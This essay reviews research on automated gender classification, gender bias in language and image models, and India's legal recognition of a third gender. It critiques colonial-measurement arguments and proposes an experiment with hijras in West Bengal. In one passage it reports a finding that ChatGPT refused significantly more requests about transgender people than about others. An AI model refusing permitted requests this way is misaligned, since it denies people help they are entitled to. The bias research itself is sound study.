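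In 2019, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker tested four commercial services on photographs grouped by hashtags such as "#transwoman". Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025) reproduce the results in *Fairness Through Feedback*. On average, the services correctly labelled 98.3% of women, 97.6% of men, 87.3% of trans women and 70.5% of trans men. Amazon's service correctly labelled only 61.7% of trans men. The services could not correctly label non-binary people because they had no non-binary label. People who post photographs under these hashtags may not look like others of their gender, so the rates could differ in other samples, but that alone is unlikely to explain the 27-point gap between men and trans men.

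### Does the history explain the software?

A practice's origins do not show what it does now. Chemists, for example, adopted the alchemists' furnaces and flasks but not their hope of turning lead into gold. A critic who calls automated gender classification a continuation of colonial measurement has to show either that developers took the idea from colonial science or that the software now serves the same function.

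There is little evidence that developers took the idea from colonial science, and Scheuerman and colleagues weaken the case further by conceding that scientists who looked for the essence of sex mostly studied parts of the body other than the face. Ellis measured hips, other doctors examined genitals, and later researchers turned to chromosomes and the brain. Physiognomists looked for race and character in faces. The first two premises therefore describe different projects, neither of which involved reading gender from a face.

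Scheuerman and colleagues mention one partial exception. Some nineteenth-century craniologists held that certain facial angles indicated intelligence. When they found that women scored better than men on average, they pointed out that children often did too, and classed women as intellectually underdeveloped. But these craniologists were ranking two groups they could already tell apart. Scheuerman and colleagues accept that automated analysis does something new by combining the two histories, so "continuation" is a rather strong word.

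Convenience is a simpler explanation. Cameras capture faces easily, without the person having to undress or consent. Two labels are also convenient, because existing photographs already have them and an advertiser may want only two versions of a poster. Scheuerman and colleagues accept that convenience played a part but reply that nobody could have imagined such technology without the colonial view of the world. This is hard to believe. People guess strangers' sex from their faces every day, and Tang China kept household registers without European influence, so a society with no colonial past could probably have thought of automating the guess.

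Even so, convenience explains less than it seems to. Only whoever runs the software benefits from not needing consent. If a company had to ask each person their gender, some would give answers that fit neither of its two labels.

The third premise also attributes more to the software than the software needs to classify people. A program can guess gender from hair length even if nobody involved thinks that hair length makes someone a woman. Quaresmini and Zanotti note that hairstyle seems to matter even in systems meant to analyse only the face. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, cite a finding that background colours can predict the gender label even without the person in the picture. The software uses whatever correlates with the label in its training data, whether or not it is part of an essence of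 gender.

People introduce the idea of a gender essence when they decide what a classifier's labels mean. Giggle, a social network for women, used face analysis to check applicants and described its method as "Bio-Science, not pseudo-science like phrenology". Its creators acknowledged that trans women would have trouble with the check and need to take extra steps. The computer scientist Karl Ricanek compiled a dataset of trans people's YouTube videos, largely without their consent, to study how hormones affect face recognition. He justified the project by citing the danger that a terrorist might take hormones to cross a border. The dataset is no longer available.

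Cases like these support a better defence of auto-essentialization, based on what colonial measurers and users of gender classifiers assume and do, regardless of whether one practice descends from the other. Both groups assume that an outsider can tell what kind of person someone is from their body, and that this judgement counts for more than the person's own account. Both sort people into only two kinds. If the bodies of one population also serve as the standard, most of the people misclassified will be from outside that population.

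A critic who follows Lugones needs to show that a two-value gender field works differently by race. *Gender Shades* is good evidence of this, at least for 2017, when the software it tested often classified dark-skinned women as men. Buolamwini drew the connection herself in a 2018 spoken-word piece, *AI, Ain't I A Woman?*, whose title echoes Sojourner Truth. In it, Amazon's software labels a photograph of the anti-lynching journalist Ida B. Wells as male, with 92.9% confidence.

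Face++, the product of a company based in China, was slightly more accurate for darker-skinned men than for lighter-skinned men, so whiteness was not its standard for men. Yet it did worst on darker-skinned women, as the American products did. The company may have adopted a standard of womanhood from Western companies along with their photographs. It is equally possible that several companies, each for its own reasons, had too few pictures of dark-skinned women.

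After the audit, all three companies released versions with smaller gaps between the groups. The companies could therefore at least partly remove the racial disparity while keeping the product's basic function, which is to assign one of two gender labels. Scheuerman and colleagues count the improved versions as auto-essentialization too, because they still infer gender from the face. This position is consistent, but accuracy figures cannot test this part of the thesis, since low error rates would not count against it even though high ones would support it.

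The audits also include no one whose gender comes from outside the Western categories. The 2019 test used English hashtags, and Keyes points out that *The Misgendering Machines* works within a Western view of gender. A closer test of the colonial claim would compare how often the software's labels conflict with the stated genders of hijras and of white trans women in Europe, using portraits matched for lighting and quality. It would also have to track what happens when people in each group complain. If staff believed the white trans women and sent the hijras away, that would be much closer to what Lugones described than any difference in accuracy.

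On present evidence, automated gender recognition repeats some assumptions of colonial measurement, and in 2017 it also reproduced a racial pattern in who counts as a woman. It remains unproven that the technology exists because of colonial science. This does little to weaken the criticism, because a trans man classified as a woman has the same complaint whether the system's two labels came from colonial science or from advertising.

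### Who still sells gender labels

*Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives* (Ferreira and Valença, 2026) compared three products with a list of 19 recommended practices. Amazon Rekognition and Face++ still label faces as male or female. Google removed gender labels from its Cloud Vision service in February 2020, reasoning that gender can't be reliably inferred from appearance. The service now returns "person".

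Amazon tells customers that its gender label is not meant to categorise anyone's gender identity and that they should use it for statistical analysis. But the product returns a label for each face, and customers could use it to make decisions about individuals. Amazon's celebrity database lists some people as non-binary, so the company can store a third value when someone has supplied it, but its software does not infer one from a face.

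Ferreira and Valença read the companies' public documents and did not test the products. They marked a company as not following a practice if they found no evidence that it did, so a secretive company scores badly whatever it does internally. Face++ publishes almost nothing about its training data or its handling of bias. The audit reliably shows which labels the companies advertise, but not whether the 2017 error rates have changed. It also leaves out Microsoft and IBM.

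European law restricts this kind of software without banning it. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, prohibits systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Gender is not on that list, so the ban does not stop a company from using a face to guess that someone is a woman. The Act also classes software that infers "sensitive or protected attributes" from biometric data as high-risk. That category probably covers gender classification, and it brings duties such as keeping records and providing human oversight. Neither rule requires a company to ask people what their gender is.

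### Letting people correct the label

Quaresmini and Zanotti assume that companies will keep using these systems, and they propose giving the person in the picture the final say on how they are classified. People who misgender someone in conversation can apologise and correct themselves, and the proposal builds something similar into the software.

Quaresmini and Zanotti's prototype shows a user the label it has predicted and waits five seconds. A user who thinks the label is wrong can type "man", "woman" or "non-binary", and the program records that word as final. If the user leaves the space blank or runs out of time, the program treats the prediction as confirmed. The classifier was trained on photographs labelled male or female, so at first it is wrong about every non-binary person. Users may donate their corrections as training data, which Quaresmini and Zanotti expect to improve the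 classifier's accuracy over time.

They also want to limit where companies use such software. They argue that it should never decide who gets a service or a benefit, which rules out using it to screen users of women-only apps or give women automatic discounts. Their example is Roxanne Tickle, an Australian trans woman who sued the women-only app Giggle after it blocked her. The software had accepted her as a woman, but a person who reviewed her picture some months later removed her. Getting rid of the software would not have stopped people from judging her gender by her picture.

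An obvious objection is that the company could ask users their gender. Quaresmini and Zanotti raise this objection and accept that their version is slower and less automatic, which they think is justified by the gain in fairness. But that doesn't explain why the company should guess at all. If the user's word is final and nothing important depends on the label, the guess adds nothing that a question would not have provided, except for users who don't respond, who keep the label the machine guessed.

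Some groups would also have to correct the software more often than others. At the error rates of the 2019 audit, about 2 in every 100 men or women would have to correct their label, compared with 13 in every 100 trans women, 30 in every 100 trans men and every non-binary person. Quaresmini and Zanotti recognise that placing this work on people who already face discrimination may itself be an epistemic injustice, and leave the problem for later research.

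A critic concerned with silenced knowledge would object mainly to how the program handles words that are not on its list. It discards them and records its own prediction, so a hijra who types "hijra" within five seconds would be recorded under the label predicted from her face. The developers designed the list to be extended and could add the word, but they would have to know which words to add, and they would again be choosing the options for a drop-down menu. They also set aside people who reject every label, as cases that no classifier could get right. The correction mechanism therefore lets people correct a wrong prediction only if the list already includes their concept of gender.

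### Guessing about a person and estimating for a group

Dong and Wang address a conflict within research on bias. Critics reject gender prediction, but when nobody has recorded people's gender, other researchers depend on it to find out whether women are paid or hired less. Dong and Wang argue that both can be right, because a prediction can be illegitimate and still produce a valid measurement.

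On one view, a gender prediction is illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, which includes having other people recognise it. Even an accurate guess is illegitimate to some degree on this view, because it treats gender as something a stranger may announce. Legitimacy is therefore separate from validity, which is whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. For example, an oppressive state might identify its victims with perfect accuracy and still have no right to do so.

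Imputation, in their terms, is prediction that researchers use only to describe or audit an existing practice, and only to draw conclusions about groups. It is still prediction, so it is also illegitimate. But some discrimination, like that of a manager who underpays women, depends on how others see a person. A recruiter who rejects women's applications has usually seen the applicants' names but not the applicants, so for an auditor, which names recruiters take for women's matters more than each applicant's gender identity.

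This is why Dong and Wang borrow the writer Julia Serano's distinction between traditional sexism, which targets women and femininity, and oppositional sexism, which targets people who depart from gender norms. Researchers can sometimes use imputation to measure traditional sexism, but Dong and Wang think it is unsuitable for studying oppositional sexism and contributes to it.

They set demanding conditions. Researchers should impute gender only if doing so helps counter discrimination and they can't reasonably get the same benefit another way, such as from records in which people stated their own gender. They should define the target narrowly, for example as "perceived gender based on a résumé", and get their training data from people like those who make the decisions. They should avoid biometric data because using it confuses gender with sex. They should report only totals, preferably without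 first assigning each person to a category. If each of 100 applicants has a name that recruiters take for a woman's 60% of the time, a program that picks the likelier label counts 100 women, while one that adds up the probabilities counts 60.

Some existing work would fail these tests. To measure how long women and men appear on screen in films, researchers have used software that infers gender from faces, frame by frame. Dong and Wang suggest that identifying the actors and looking up their biographies or character descriptions would probably give more valid results. They are also sceptical of inferring gender from names, because no use of such guesses on real people avoids the harm of misgendering, even when the totals are sound.

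If critics reject all imputation as invalid, companies can use the same argument to escape scrutiny. In 2013 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated borrowers' race from surnames and addresses, and found racial disparities in car loans. Opponents of the bureau attacked the statistics to weaken its powers. *Gender Shades* is open to a similar attack, because Buolamwini and Gebru assigned the members of parliament a gender from their names, titles and appearances, rather than asking them, and then compared groups. The best evidence that commercial software misclassifies dark-skinned women therefore relies on outsiders' judgements of gender. Because legitimacy and validity are distinct, someone can object to those judgements and still trust the result.

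Imputation might help a critic who follows Lugones to show that an employer treats Black women worse than white women, but it would not recover knowledge that the categories leave out. In the hypothetical district of 10,000, inferring gender from names would distribute the 40 people who hold a local gender among the men and women, much as the forced male/female field did. The clinics' refusals would disappear into the two totals. Adding probabilities instead of picking labels would not bring them back, because a 60% chance of being a woman implies a 40% chance of being a man, which leaves no probability for a third gender. Dong and Wang acknowledge that classification can silence people by leaving them in residual categories, and call for other methods to study oppositional sexism. Such a method would have to start by asking the 40 people who they are.

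## What language and image models do with gender concepts outside the binary

A face classifier with two labels can't identify anyone as a hijra, but a language model has no fixed list of labels, so it could explain who hijras are or help someone find a word in an ancestral language. Critics expect models to omit such concepts, describe them badly or replace them with Western ones. Researchers have tested at length how models treat women, men, and transgender and non-binary people, but have hardly tested how they treat hijras, muxes or nádleehí, so most of the evidence about those concepts is indirect.

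### How a rare concept drops out

A language model learns by predicting text piece by piece, and it has few examples to learn from when a word is rare. The software usually keeps a common word such as "woman" as a single piece but splits a rare one into several. Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025), in *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, cite research that links this splitting to mistakes with English pronouns such as "xe" and "fae". Models probably handle *nádleehí* no better, especially since its few examples are divided between that spelling and *nádleeh*.

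Rarer terms can also disappear when the program chooses its words. If a model describing someone who blesses newborns in Kolkata gives "transgender" a probability of 60% and "hijra" 40%, a program that always picks the likelier word will write "transgender" every time, and users will never see "hijra". Chatbots usually allow some randomness, which reduces this effect.

Translating into English can also add a gender that the original did not mention. Bengali does not distinguish "he" from "she". In *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) had ChatGPT translate sentences about people's occupations from Bengali repeatedly over ten days, and from Farsi, Malay, Tagalog, Thai and Turkish once each. ChatGPT tended to use "he" or "she" according to the stereotype of the job, although it could have used "they". In the same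 way, ChatGPT might add a male or female pronoun when translating a Bengali sentence about a hijra.

Their image study from the same year, *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man*, found a similar default in the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its pictures of "a person" were most similar to its pictures of men and least similar to those of non-binary people.

Models released since 2023 still mishandle pronouns. *ProText* (2026), a test of how models handle longer English texts, found that they misgendered people less than 5% of the time when the text contained "he" or "she". When it contained "they" or no pronoun, models often added gendered pronouns, using "she" for nurses and "he" for doctors. For neutral phrases such as "healthcare worker", they used masculine pronouns more often than feminine ones.

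### What models associate with gender words

Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, looked at the probabilities behind such choices. They tested 16 openly available models, from GPT-2 and other early systems to Llama 3.1 and Mixtral. Each model received the start of a sentence, such as "The person who has testosterone is", and the researchers recorded how probable it made each of seven endings: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". Ten sentence openings covered five traits usually considered male and five usually considered female. In simplified form, the score for each model was:

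score = average log probability of conventional endings − average log probability of the others

"A man" counts as conventional after "testosterone", and "a woman" after "estrogen". All 16 scores were above zero and rose with model size, from 0.42 for the smallest model to 3.22 for Mixtral. The rank correlation between size and score was 0.89, where 1 would mean that every larger model scored higher.

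The larger models were often newer and trained on different text, so size may not be the cause. But within each family, the largest model scored higher than the smallest. A high score may not be a fault. Most people with a prostate are men, so a model could score higher because it had learned more about the population. The association does harm when it overrides what a particular person has said, which the audit did not test. For example, a trans man might tell a chatbot that he has a uterus, and it might then call him a woman.

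Hafner and colleagues compared the gender words with 47 random nouns, including "courthouse" and "windscreen". Mixtral consistently rated "two-spirit", "genderqueer" and "genderfluid" as less likely endings than the typical random noun. One of the older models did so for every gender term except "a man" and "a woman". The small number of Two-Spirit people justifies a low probability for "two-spirit", but not one below that of words like "courthouse", which don't describe people. However, the test measures only how readily a model produces a word, and a model that seldom produces "two-spirit" might still explain it correctly when asked.

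Hafner and colleagues also started with a gender and measured the probability that the models assigned to 110 illnesses. Compared with "a man", the words for trans and gender-diverse people raised the probability of mental illnesses relative to physical ones. Actual rates of illness might explain part of this pattern, but the researchers did not compare them with the models' associations. They worry that software based on such a model could mistakenly attribute a patient's physical symptoms to their mental health. However, the study involved no patients or diagnoses, and it tested the models before the further training that turns them into chatbots.

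Further training may change a model's explicit statements about a group more than its associations with that group. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) used word-association tasks in English and Spanish. Models including GPT-4o showed bias against transgender people in these tasks, but when researchers asked them directly, they answered that assigning negative traits to transgender people would be wrong. An audit that relied on direct questions would have missed this bias.

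### What instructions can fix

Some mistakes are fairly easy to reduce. Sitaram and colleagues wrote instructions for avoiding misgendering in 42 languages and dialects, starting from a style guide that ten native speakers of each language reviewed. They then had GPT-4o summarise 20 invented meetings per language, in which some participants had a stated gender and others did not. Three native speakers per language judged the summaries in 27 of the languages.

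Without the instructions, 70% of summaries included a gender that nobody had mentioned, and 26% got a stated gender wrong. With them, the figures fell to 24% and 14%, and the judges rated the summaries slightly higher for quality. But mistakes about stated genders declined in only 54% of the languages and rose slightly in a few, including Spanish and Russian.

The native speakers disagreed about what good language would look like. German speakers were divided over using an asterisk to make nouns gender-neutral, and a Croatian speaker compared such changes to "trying to install a jet engine onto a Harley-Davidson". Sitaram and colleagues note that some people reject gender-neutral language as Western imperialism. Replacing "he" with a new neutral form may therefore seem to some speakers like another foreign rule, even if it suits non-binary people who speak the same language.

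The genders in the test were mostly Western: male, female, non-binary, genderfluid and unspecified. Thai was among the 42 languages, but no participant in the scenarios was a *kathoey*. The list included no South Asian language and no Indigenous language of the Americas or Australia. Sitaram and colleagues acknowledge the absence of Bantu languages, which have up to 18 noun classes, though these are grammatical categories rather than genders people live in.

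The study also gives a reason to distrust cheaper audits that replace human judges with a model. When GPT-4o judged whether summaries contained mistakes about gender, it scored 0.14 for agreement with the human judges, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a model judges gender mistakes this badly in well-documented languages, researchers should not rely on one to check a description of a nádleehí.

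### Omission, simplification and narrow stories

A model that avoids every wrong pronoun can still leave out a people. In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) distinguish omission, where a culture does not appear, from simplification, where it appears only in a one-sided form. They used cities in their tests because lists of cities are more uniform around the world than lists of ethnic groups.

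Researchers measured simplification by having Google's PaLM model write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities, and in December 2022 annotators marked the themes in each. Eight of the ten cities whose descriptions mentioned culture most often were Western, while nine of the ten whose descriptions mentioned it least often were in Africa or Asia. Descriptions of African cities were more likely to discuss the economy than descriptions of cities on any other continent. To measure omission, the researchers collected 280 travel recommendations from PaLM 2. None mentioned a city in Western, Central or Eastern Africa, and every recommendation for Northern Europe named London.

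These results don't directly concern gender, and both models are now several generations old, but the method would work well for gender concepts. To test omission, a researcher could ask a model what genders people recognise in different parts of the world and count how often *sipiniq* appears. To test simplification, they could check whether its descriptions of hijras mention households, gurus and blessings, or only "a third gender". Someone would still have to decide what a good answer contains. A short answer can't list every people's roles, so leaving out *sipiniq* is a fault only in some answers, such as one about Inuit families.

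In *AI and Settler-colonial Cis-hetero Hegemony* (2025), Bennett, Liddelow-Hunt and colleagues, an Australian team whose members are Indigenous, queer or both, asked ChatGPT about life's purpose. They then gave it three instructions: "Indigenise response", "queer response" and "Indigenise and queer response". The first answer was about personal joy, growth and leaving a legacy. The Indigenised answer was about nature, community, ancestors and sharing knowledge, and the queer answer was about radical kindness and LGBTQ+ rights. The researchers described the combined answer as a "randomised mash-up" of the others.

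They object that the Indigenous answer left out colonialism and the struggle for self-determination, while the queer answer allowed for no life outside politics. This perceptive reading fits what Lugones said about combining categories, since joining "Indigenous" to "queer" did not produce an account of anyone who is both. But one question to one chatbot can't show how common such answers are. The instructions also invited generalities. An Aboriginal elder told to "Indigenise" a text might reasonably ask which people it was about, so a fairer test would name a specific people.

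*Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2025) found that the narrowing extends to ordinary queer life. The study tested four open models, and a later revision included Qwen3.5, a model from 2026. It assigned the models roles in everyday conversations, such as those with landlords or doctors, and generated 100 replies to each prompt. When Google's Gemma played a man who was not gay or trans, its reply was about a family holiday, but when it played a gay man, the reply was a complaint about an aunt who had called his boyfriend "just a friend".

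Either reply is plausible on its own, but across thousands of replies, the topics for queer characters differed measurably from those for others in all five settings. In a separate check, LGBTQ+ annotators read conversations from which the researchers had removed words for identity. The researchers estimated that 38% of Gemma's queer characters and 74% of Llama's were still clearly recognisable as queer. Letters of recommendation varied much less by identity, which suggests that the models can write about queer people's work without making it about their identity.

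Some of the difference may be accurate, because queer people do face conflicts that others don't. Ghosal and colleagues allow for this, but argue that it should not dominate a conversation about a lease. But a hijra's household and ritual work are part of what makes her a hijra, so a story that leaves them out to treat her like everyone else would also misdescribe her.

### Supportive answers to hostile questions

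Language models can give supportive answers about trans people even when their training text and users' questions are hostile. For *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter*, Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2025) put questions about trans people from Quora, a public question-and-answer website, to ChatGPT and Llama. The team tested 825 questions in late 2023, according to Northeastern University's *When asking LLMs questions on trans issues, the answers may surprise you* (2026). Most of the questions were hostile, but most of the answers were supportive of trans people. About 12% of the answers were openly transphobic.

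Hostile questions often received kinder and better-informed answers than they invited, which is strong evidence that models do not always amplify prejudice. The researchers found subtler problems in many of the supportive answers, such as outdated terms, poor medical information and a tendency to present every complex issue as having two sides. Trans members of the team noticed hostile undertones that their cisgender colleagues missed, and the trans members did not always agree with one another.

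Whether a model should give a balanced answer depends on the question. An answer about how well a medical treatment works should reflect the strength of the evidence. Two-Spirit people exist, however, and an answer that treats their existence as a matter of opinion discredits them. *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices* (Ungless, Dev and colleagues, 2025) surveyed trans and non-binary Americans, who most often wanted models to present both sides of polarising topics, such as access to bathrooms, while endorsing the side that supports trans people.

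The same project surveyed 120 people and held workshops with 20 experts from the community to list the harms they feared. Several worried that chatbots would present life outside the gender binary as something new and Western. One Two-Spirit expert said that people think of gender "as a separate thing", although culture can shape it too. This expert also feared that people would ask a chatbot instead of trans elders, and that oral history would be lost as a result. These are informed predictions, and the small trial that accompanied them, with five models and 972 prompts, tested other harms. Its results were mixed. No model focused on gender transition in more than 20% of its texts about transgender people, and only ChatGPT refused significantly more requests about transgender people than about others.

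A chatbot might also spread knowledge that few books contain. The Quora study could not show this for hijras or nádleehí, because it looked at English questions about trans identity. A model whose answers are courteous to trans people may still call every hijra a trans woman, and the courteous tone would make the mistake harder to notice.

### What attitudes to AI can show

People whom AI models often misdescribe might be expected to view AI more negatively. *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively* (Haimson, 2025) describes a University of Michigan survey of 742 people in the United States, which deliberately included extra trans, non-binary and disabled people and members of racial minorities. The researchers asked people what they thought AI would do for their lives and jobs, how favourably they saw it and how likely they were to use it. Non-binary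 people had the most negative views, and trans people overall were also significantly more negative than cisgender people.

The University of Michigan's *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025) suggests that experience with systems such as face recognition may explain the distrust. This is plausible, but the survey asked about AI in general, so it can't show whether people were reacting to bad translations, threats to their jobs or surveillance cameras. Age, politics and occupation may also affect people's views. Black participants were more positive than white ones, even though researchers have documented racial bias in many AI systems, and Haimson expressly rejects the conclusion that AI serves Black Americans better. Attitudes are therefore a poor measure of how badly a system treats a group.

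People who distrust AI in general can still trust a chatbot for a particular job. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed people of different genders about ChatGPT and found relatively high trust in its performance among non-binary participants. A nurse or employer who requires people to use AI should take their distrust seriously, because people who distrust it may withhold information. The survey supports that advice but does not show that a model has silenced anyone.

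### Who the tests leave out

The studies of bias tend to use the categories that the critics dispute, even when they move beyond English or beyond two genders.

| Study | Gender terms tested | Who judged the output |
|---|---|---|
| Hafner and colleagues | "A man", "a woman" and five others, including "two-spirit" | Nobody; the test used probabilities |
| Sitaram and colleagues | Male, female, non-binary, genderfluid, unspecified | Native speakers |
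| Ghosal and colleagues | 20 queer phrases in English, such as "trans woman", and 12 others | LGBTQ+ annotators, for a sample |
| Bennett and colleagues | "Queer", alone and with "Indigenise" | Indigenous and queer researchers |

The lack of measurements for genders outside the binary is clearest in South Asia. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) measured bias in texts that models wrote in South Asian languages, using a region-specific list of biased expressions. In to-do lists in Indo-Aryan languages, the family that includes Hindi and Bengali, the bias score was 0.307 for females and 0.043 for males. The comparison includes no score for hijras, who live in the region and speak these languages. Research on images has a similar limit. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) coded every person in the images as looking male or female, to establish a baseline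 that others could replicate.

Zarei and Garcia (2026), in *Large Language Models Limitations in Representing Filipino Transgender and Non-Binary Identities*, reviewed 36 studies and found that only a few dealt with AI and LGBTQ people in Southeast Asia. They found none that prompted a model in Swardspeak, a playful and fast-changing language of LGBTQ Filipinos. They also say Filipino lacks established words for some English categories, including "non-binary". English also lacks a word for *bakla*, which combines gender expression with sexual orientation, but a test that starts from the English categories will find gaps only in Filipino.

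### Misdescription and epistemic harm

There is good evidence that models misdescribe trans and non-binary people, by adding genders nobody stated or giving queer characters a narrower range of concerns. Misdescription is an epistemic harm only if relevant knowledge fails to reach people who act on the output and the failure has an unjust source. Very few of these studies observed anyone acting on an output.

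The mistakes in the meeting summaries come closest to epistemic violence. A transcript gave someone's gender, the summary changed it, and a colleague who had missed the meeting would have had only the summary to rely on. But the meetings were invented, so no real person went unheard. The openly transphobic answers in the Quora study could also discredit trans people, if readers believed them. In the translation study, ChatGPT added a gender where the speaker had stated none, which distorts the statement but does not overrule anyone. The probabilities in Hafner and colleagues' audit are a reason to look for harm in products built on those models, but are not themselves an instance of harm.

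It is easier to argue that the models' poor handling of these concepts has an unjust source. The peoples whose concepts are missing had little say in what reached the web or in how developers used it, and colonial schooling and law had often already suppressed the concepts. A developer could answer that models handle rare words of every kind badly, including the names of obscure tools. Settling this would require comparing how models handle rare gender concepts with how they handle equally rare concepts of other kinds.

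### An experiment that would test the claim

Hijras in West Bengal would be a good group to study first, because Bengali is a major language and their role is well documented. Hijra organisations would have to agree to the study, decide which knowledge to keep out of it and control the answers afterwards. Since a guru may not speak for the whole household, the researchers should also recruit junior members and, separately, kotis.

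Each participant would write a short first-person account in Bengali, such as a request for help from a clinic, and say in advance which English words they accept for themselves, which for some may include "transgender". Several current models would then translate the accounts into English and summarise them. Other hijras who read English, without knowing which model produced a summary, would judge whether it kept the writer's meaning, oversimplified it, replaced it with another identity or omitted it.

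The comparison groups matter most. *Patuas*, Bengal's hereditary scroll painters, could write similar accounts, provided that their name is about as rare in English text as "hijra". British participants could write in English about being genderfluid, or about being a church bell-ringer. If E is the share of summaries that lose or distort the identity, the effect of interest is:

effect = (E for hijras − E for patuas) − (E for genderfluid people − E for bell-ringers)

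Suppose the four shares are 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%. The effect is then (40 − 25) − (20 − 15), or 10 percentage points, which is the extra loss for a Bengali gender concept beyond what Bengali origin and gender would each add alone. If the effect were near zero, critics would have to attribute the loss to rarity, translation or a general difficulty with gender. The researchers would need about 120 accounts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% for hijras and 15% for patuas. The four-way comparison would need considerably more accounts.

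The models should also perform the task twice, once with the account alone and once with a page of background written by hijras. If the errors disappeared the second time, the models had lacked information. If a model given the background still wrote "trans woman" for someone who had rejected the term, lack of information would not explain the error.

The researchers would need a second stage with clinic staff to find out whether anyone is silenced. Half the staff would receive a model's summary that had replaced the writer's identity, and half would receive a summary that hijras had approved. All would then watch a recording of the patient describing herself in her own words and write the notes for her file. If staff who had read the model's summary wrote its label instead of hers more often than the other group did, the summary would have kept her knowledge from people who act on it. If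 both groups wrote down what she said, the model's summary would have been wrong but would not have silenced her.

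## Does official recognition of a third category repair the harm? India since 2009

Hijras in West Bengal already have the official third category that many critics of two-value forms ask for. India's Election Commission gave voters a third gender option in 2009. Courts and parliament later added a right to choose one's own gender, a law against discrimination and an identity card. In 2026 parliament removed the right to choose but kept hijras in the law by name. India's experience shows what recognition can do for people whom a two-value field leaves out, and how easily a government can change the terms of that recognition.

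### A third option and the people it counted

In 2009 the Election Commission told the states to add "other" to their voter registration forms, according to Washington Blade's *Activists push for LGBTQ-inclusive India penal code*. The 2011 census offered the same option and counted 487,803 people under it, or 0.04% of the population. PRS Legislative Research, an independent Indian institute that analyses bills, explains in its briefing *Issues for Consideration* that "other" was for people who identified as neither male nor female.

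News reports often give 487,803 as the number of transgender people in India, a figure that excludes trans women who answered "female". Brindaalakshmi points out in *Transgender erasure in AI* that nobody made clear who belonged in the category. Activists and researchers also think the count was too low, because many people feared stigma or were misclassified.

Officials nevertheless used the count to divide money for transgender people among the states. Some states, including Meghalaya, cited their low numbers as the reason they had no policy. A state where stigma kept people from choosing "other" would therefore get less money to reduce the stigma.

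In 2014 the Supreme Court went much further in *National Legal Services Authority v. Union of India* (NALSA). It held that transgender people may decide for themselves whether the law recognises them as male, female or a third gender, and that officials may not require surgery first. One of the judges, quoted in the Washington Blade, treated recognition as a matter of human rights, not medicine or social policy. The court also told governments to treat transgender people as a disadvantaged class and to reserve places for them in education and public employment.

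### What the 2019 Act required

Parliament took five years to pass a law on the subject. The Transgender Persons (Protection of Rights) Act of 2019 covered anyone whose gender did not match the one assigned at birth. It expressly included trans men and trans women, whether or not they had had surgery, as well as intersex and genderqueer people. It also listed "socio-cultural identities" such as kinner, hijra, aravani and jogta. (Kinner is a north Indian word for hijras, aravani is an older Tamil term, and jogtas are devotees of a goddess.)

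The Act granted a right to "self-perceived gender identity", but this right covered only one of the three options in the NALSA judgment. Prerna (2026), in *New Transgender Law, in Haste to Govern Efficiently, Trods over Recognising Rights*, explains that people could get a certificate as "transgender" on their own word but needed proof of medical intervention to get one as "male" or "female". A trans woman who had never thought of herself as a third gender could therefore self-identify only as "transgender", a label she did not want.

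Many officials demanded medical proof even for the first certificate. Passport offices and school boards refused to accept certificates, sometimes because they had received no circular about them. One passport office insisted on evidence of surgery until the Madras High Court corrected it, and Prerna reports that compliance has been uneven since. People could enforce the right in court, but someone who needs a passport next month usually can't wait for a judgment.

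By March 2026, the government had issued 32,427 certificates, equal to about 6.6% of the 2011 count, but the two groups differ because a trans man with a certificate may well have answered "male" in the census. The official figures are also inconsistent. PRS Legislative Research gives 34,000 applications in total, but the certificates issued, the 4,000 pending applications and the 5,566 rejections add up to nearly 42,000. If the rejections and certificates cover the same period, officials refused about one in seven of the applications they decided. The Act gave rejected applicants no way to appeal.

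Uptake could be low even if people had a use for recognition. Applicants faced delays, and an online application is hard for people who left school early or have no smartphone. Others may have preferred not to appear on a government list of transgender people, which is understandable in a country where colonial police once kept a register of "eunuchs".

### When one record contradicts another

A certificate is of little use until other agencies accept it. Most Indians identify themselves with Aadhaar, a 12-digit number tied to their fingerprints and iris scans, and they need a separate tax number, the PAN, for many financial transactions. The government required people to link the two. Aadhaar had a transgender option, but for years the PAN application did not, so a person recorded as transgender in Aadhaar had to apply for a PAN as male or female. The link then failed because the genders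 in the two records did not match. Officials added a third option to the PAN form only after the Supreme Court ordered it.

Each database worked as its designers intended, and the Aadhaar form was more inclusive than most. Yet for this purpose, a person who had chosen "transgender" on that form was worse off than one who had kept the old entry. Adding a category to one database can therefore exclude people from another unless someone updates both.

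The 2019 Act's procedure caused mismatches of its own. According to Brindaalakshmi, a trans woman who wanted her documents to show "female" had to take these steps:

1. She applied to the district magistrate for a certificate and a transgender identity card.
2. She used the card to change her name, and her gender to "transgender", on Aadhaar and her other documents.
3. She applied again with a medical certificate, which under the final rules could come from a therapist.
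4. She used the revised certificate to change her documents a second time, to "female".

During this process, her documents could show three different genders. If she had to correct five of them and each agency independently had an 80% chance of accepting her certificate, her chance of getting all five to match would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An agency that compares records could then suspect her of fraud because another agency had been slow or ill-informed.

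Brindaalakshmi argues that disconnected, offline records made it easier for transgender people to claim their rights. A clerk with a paper file could accept someone's explanation, and a mistake in one office stayed there. But a clerk could also refuse out of prejudice, and people with no documents would gain little from keeping the systems apart. Linking records does the most harm when an agency refuses service because of a mismatch in gender. A designer could remove much of that harm by matching people on their ID number and fingerprints without comparing gender.

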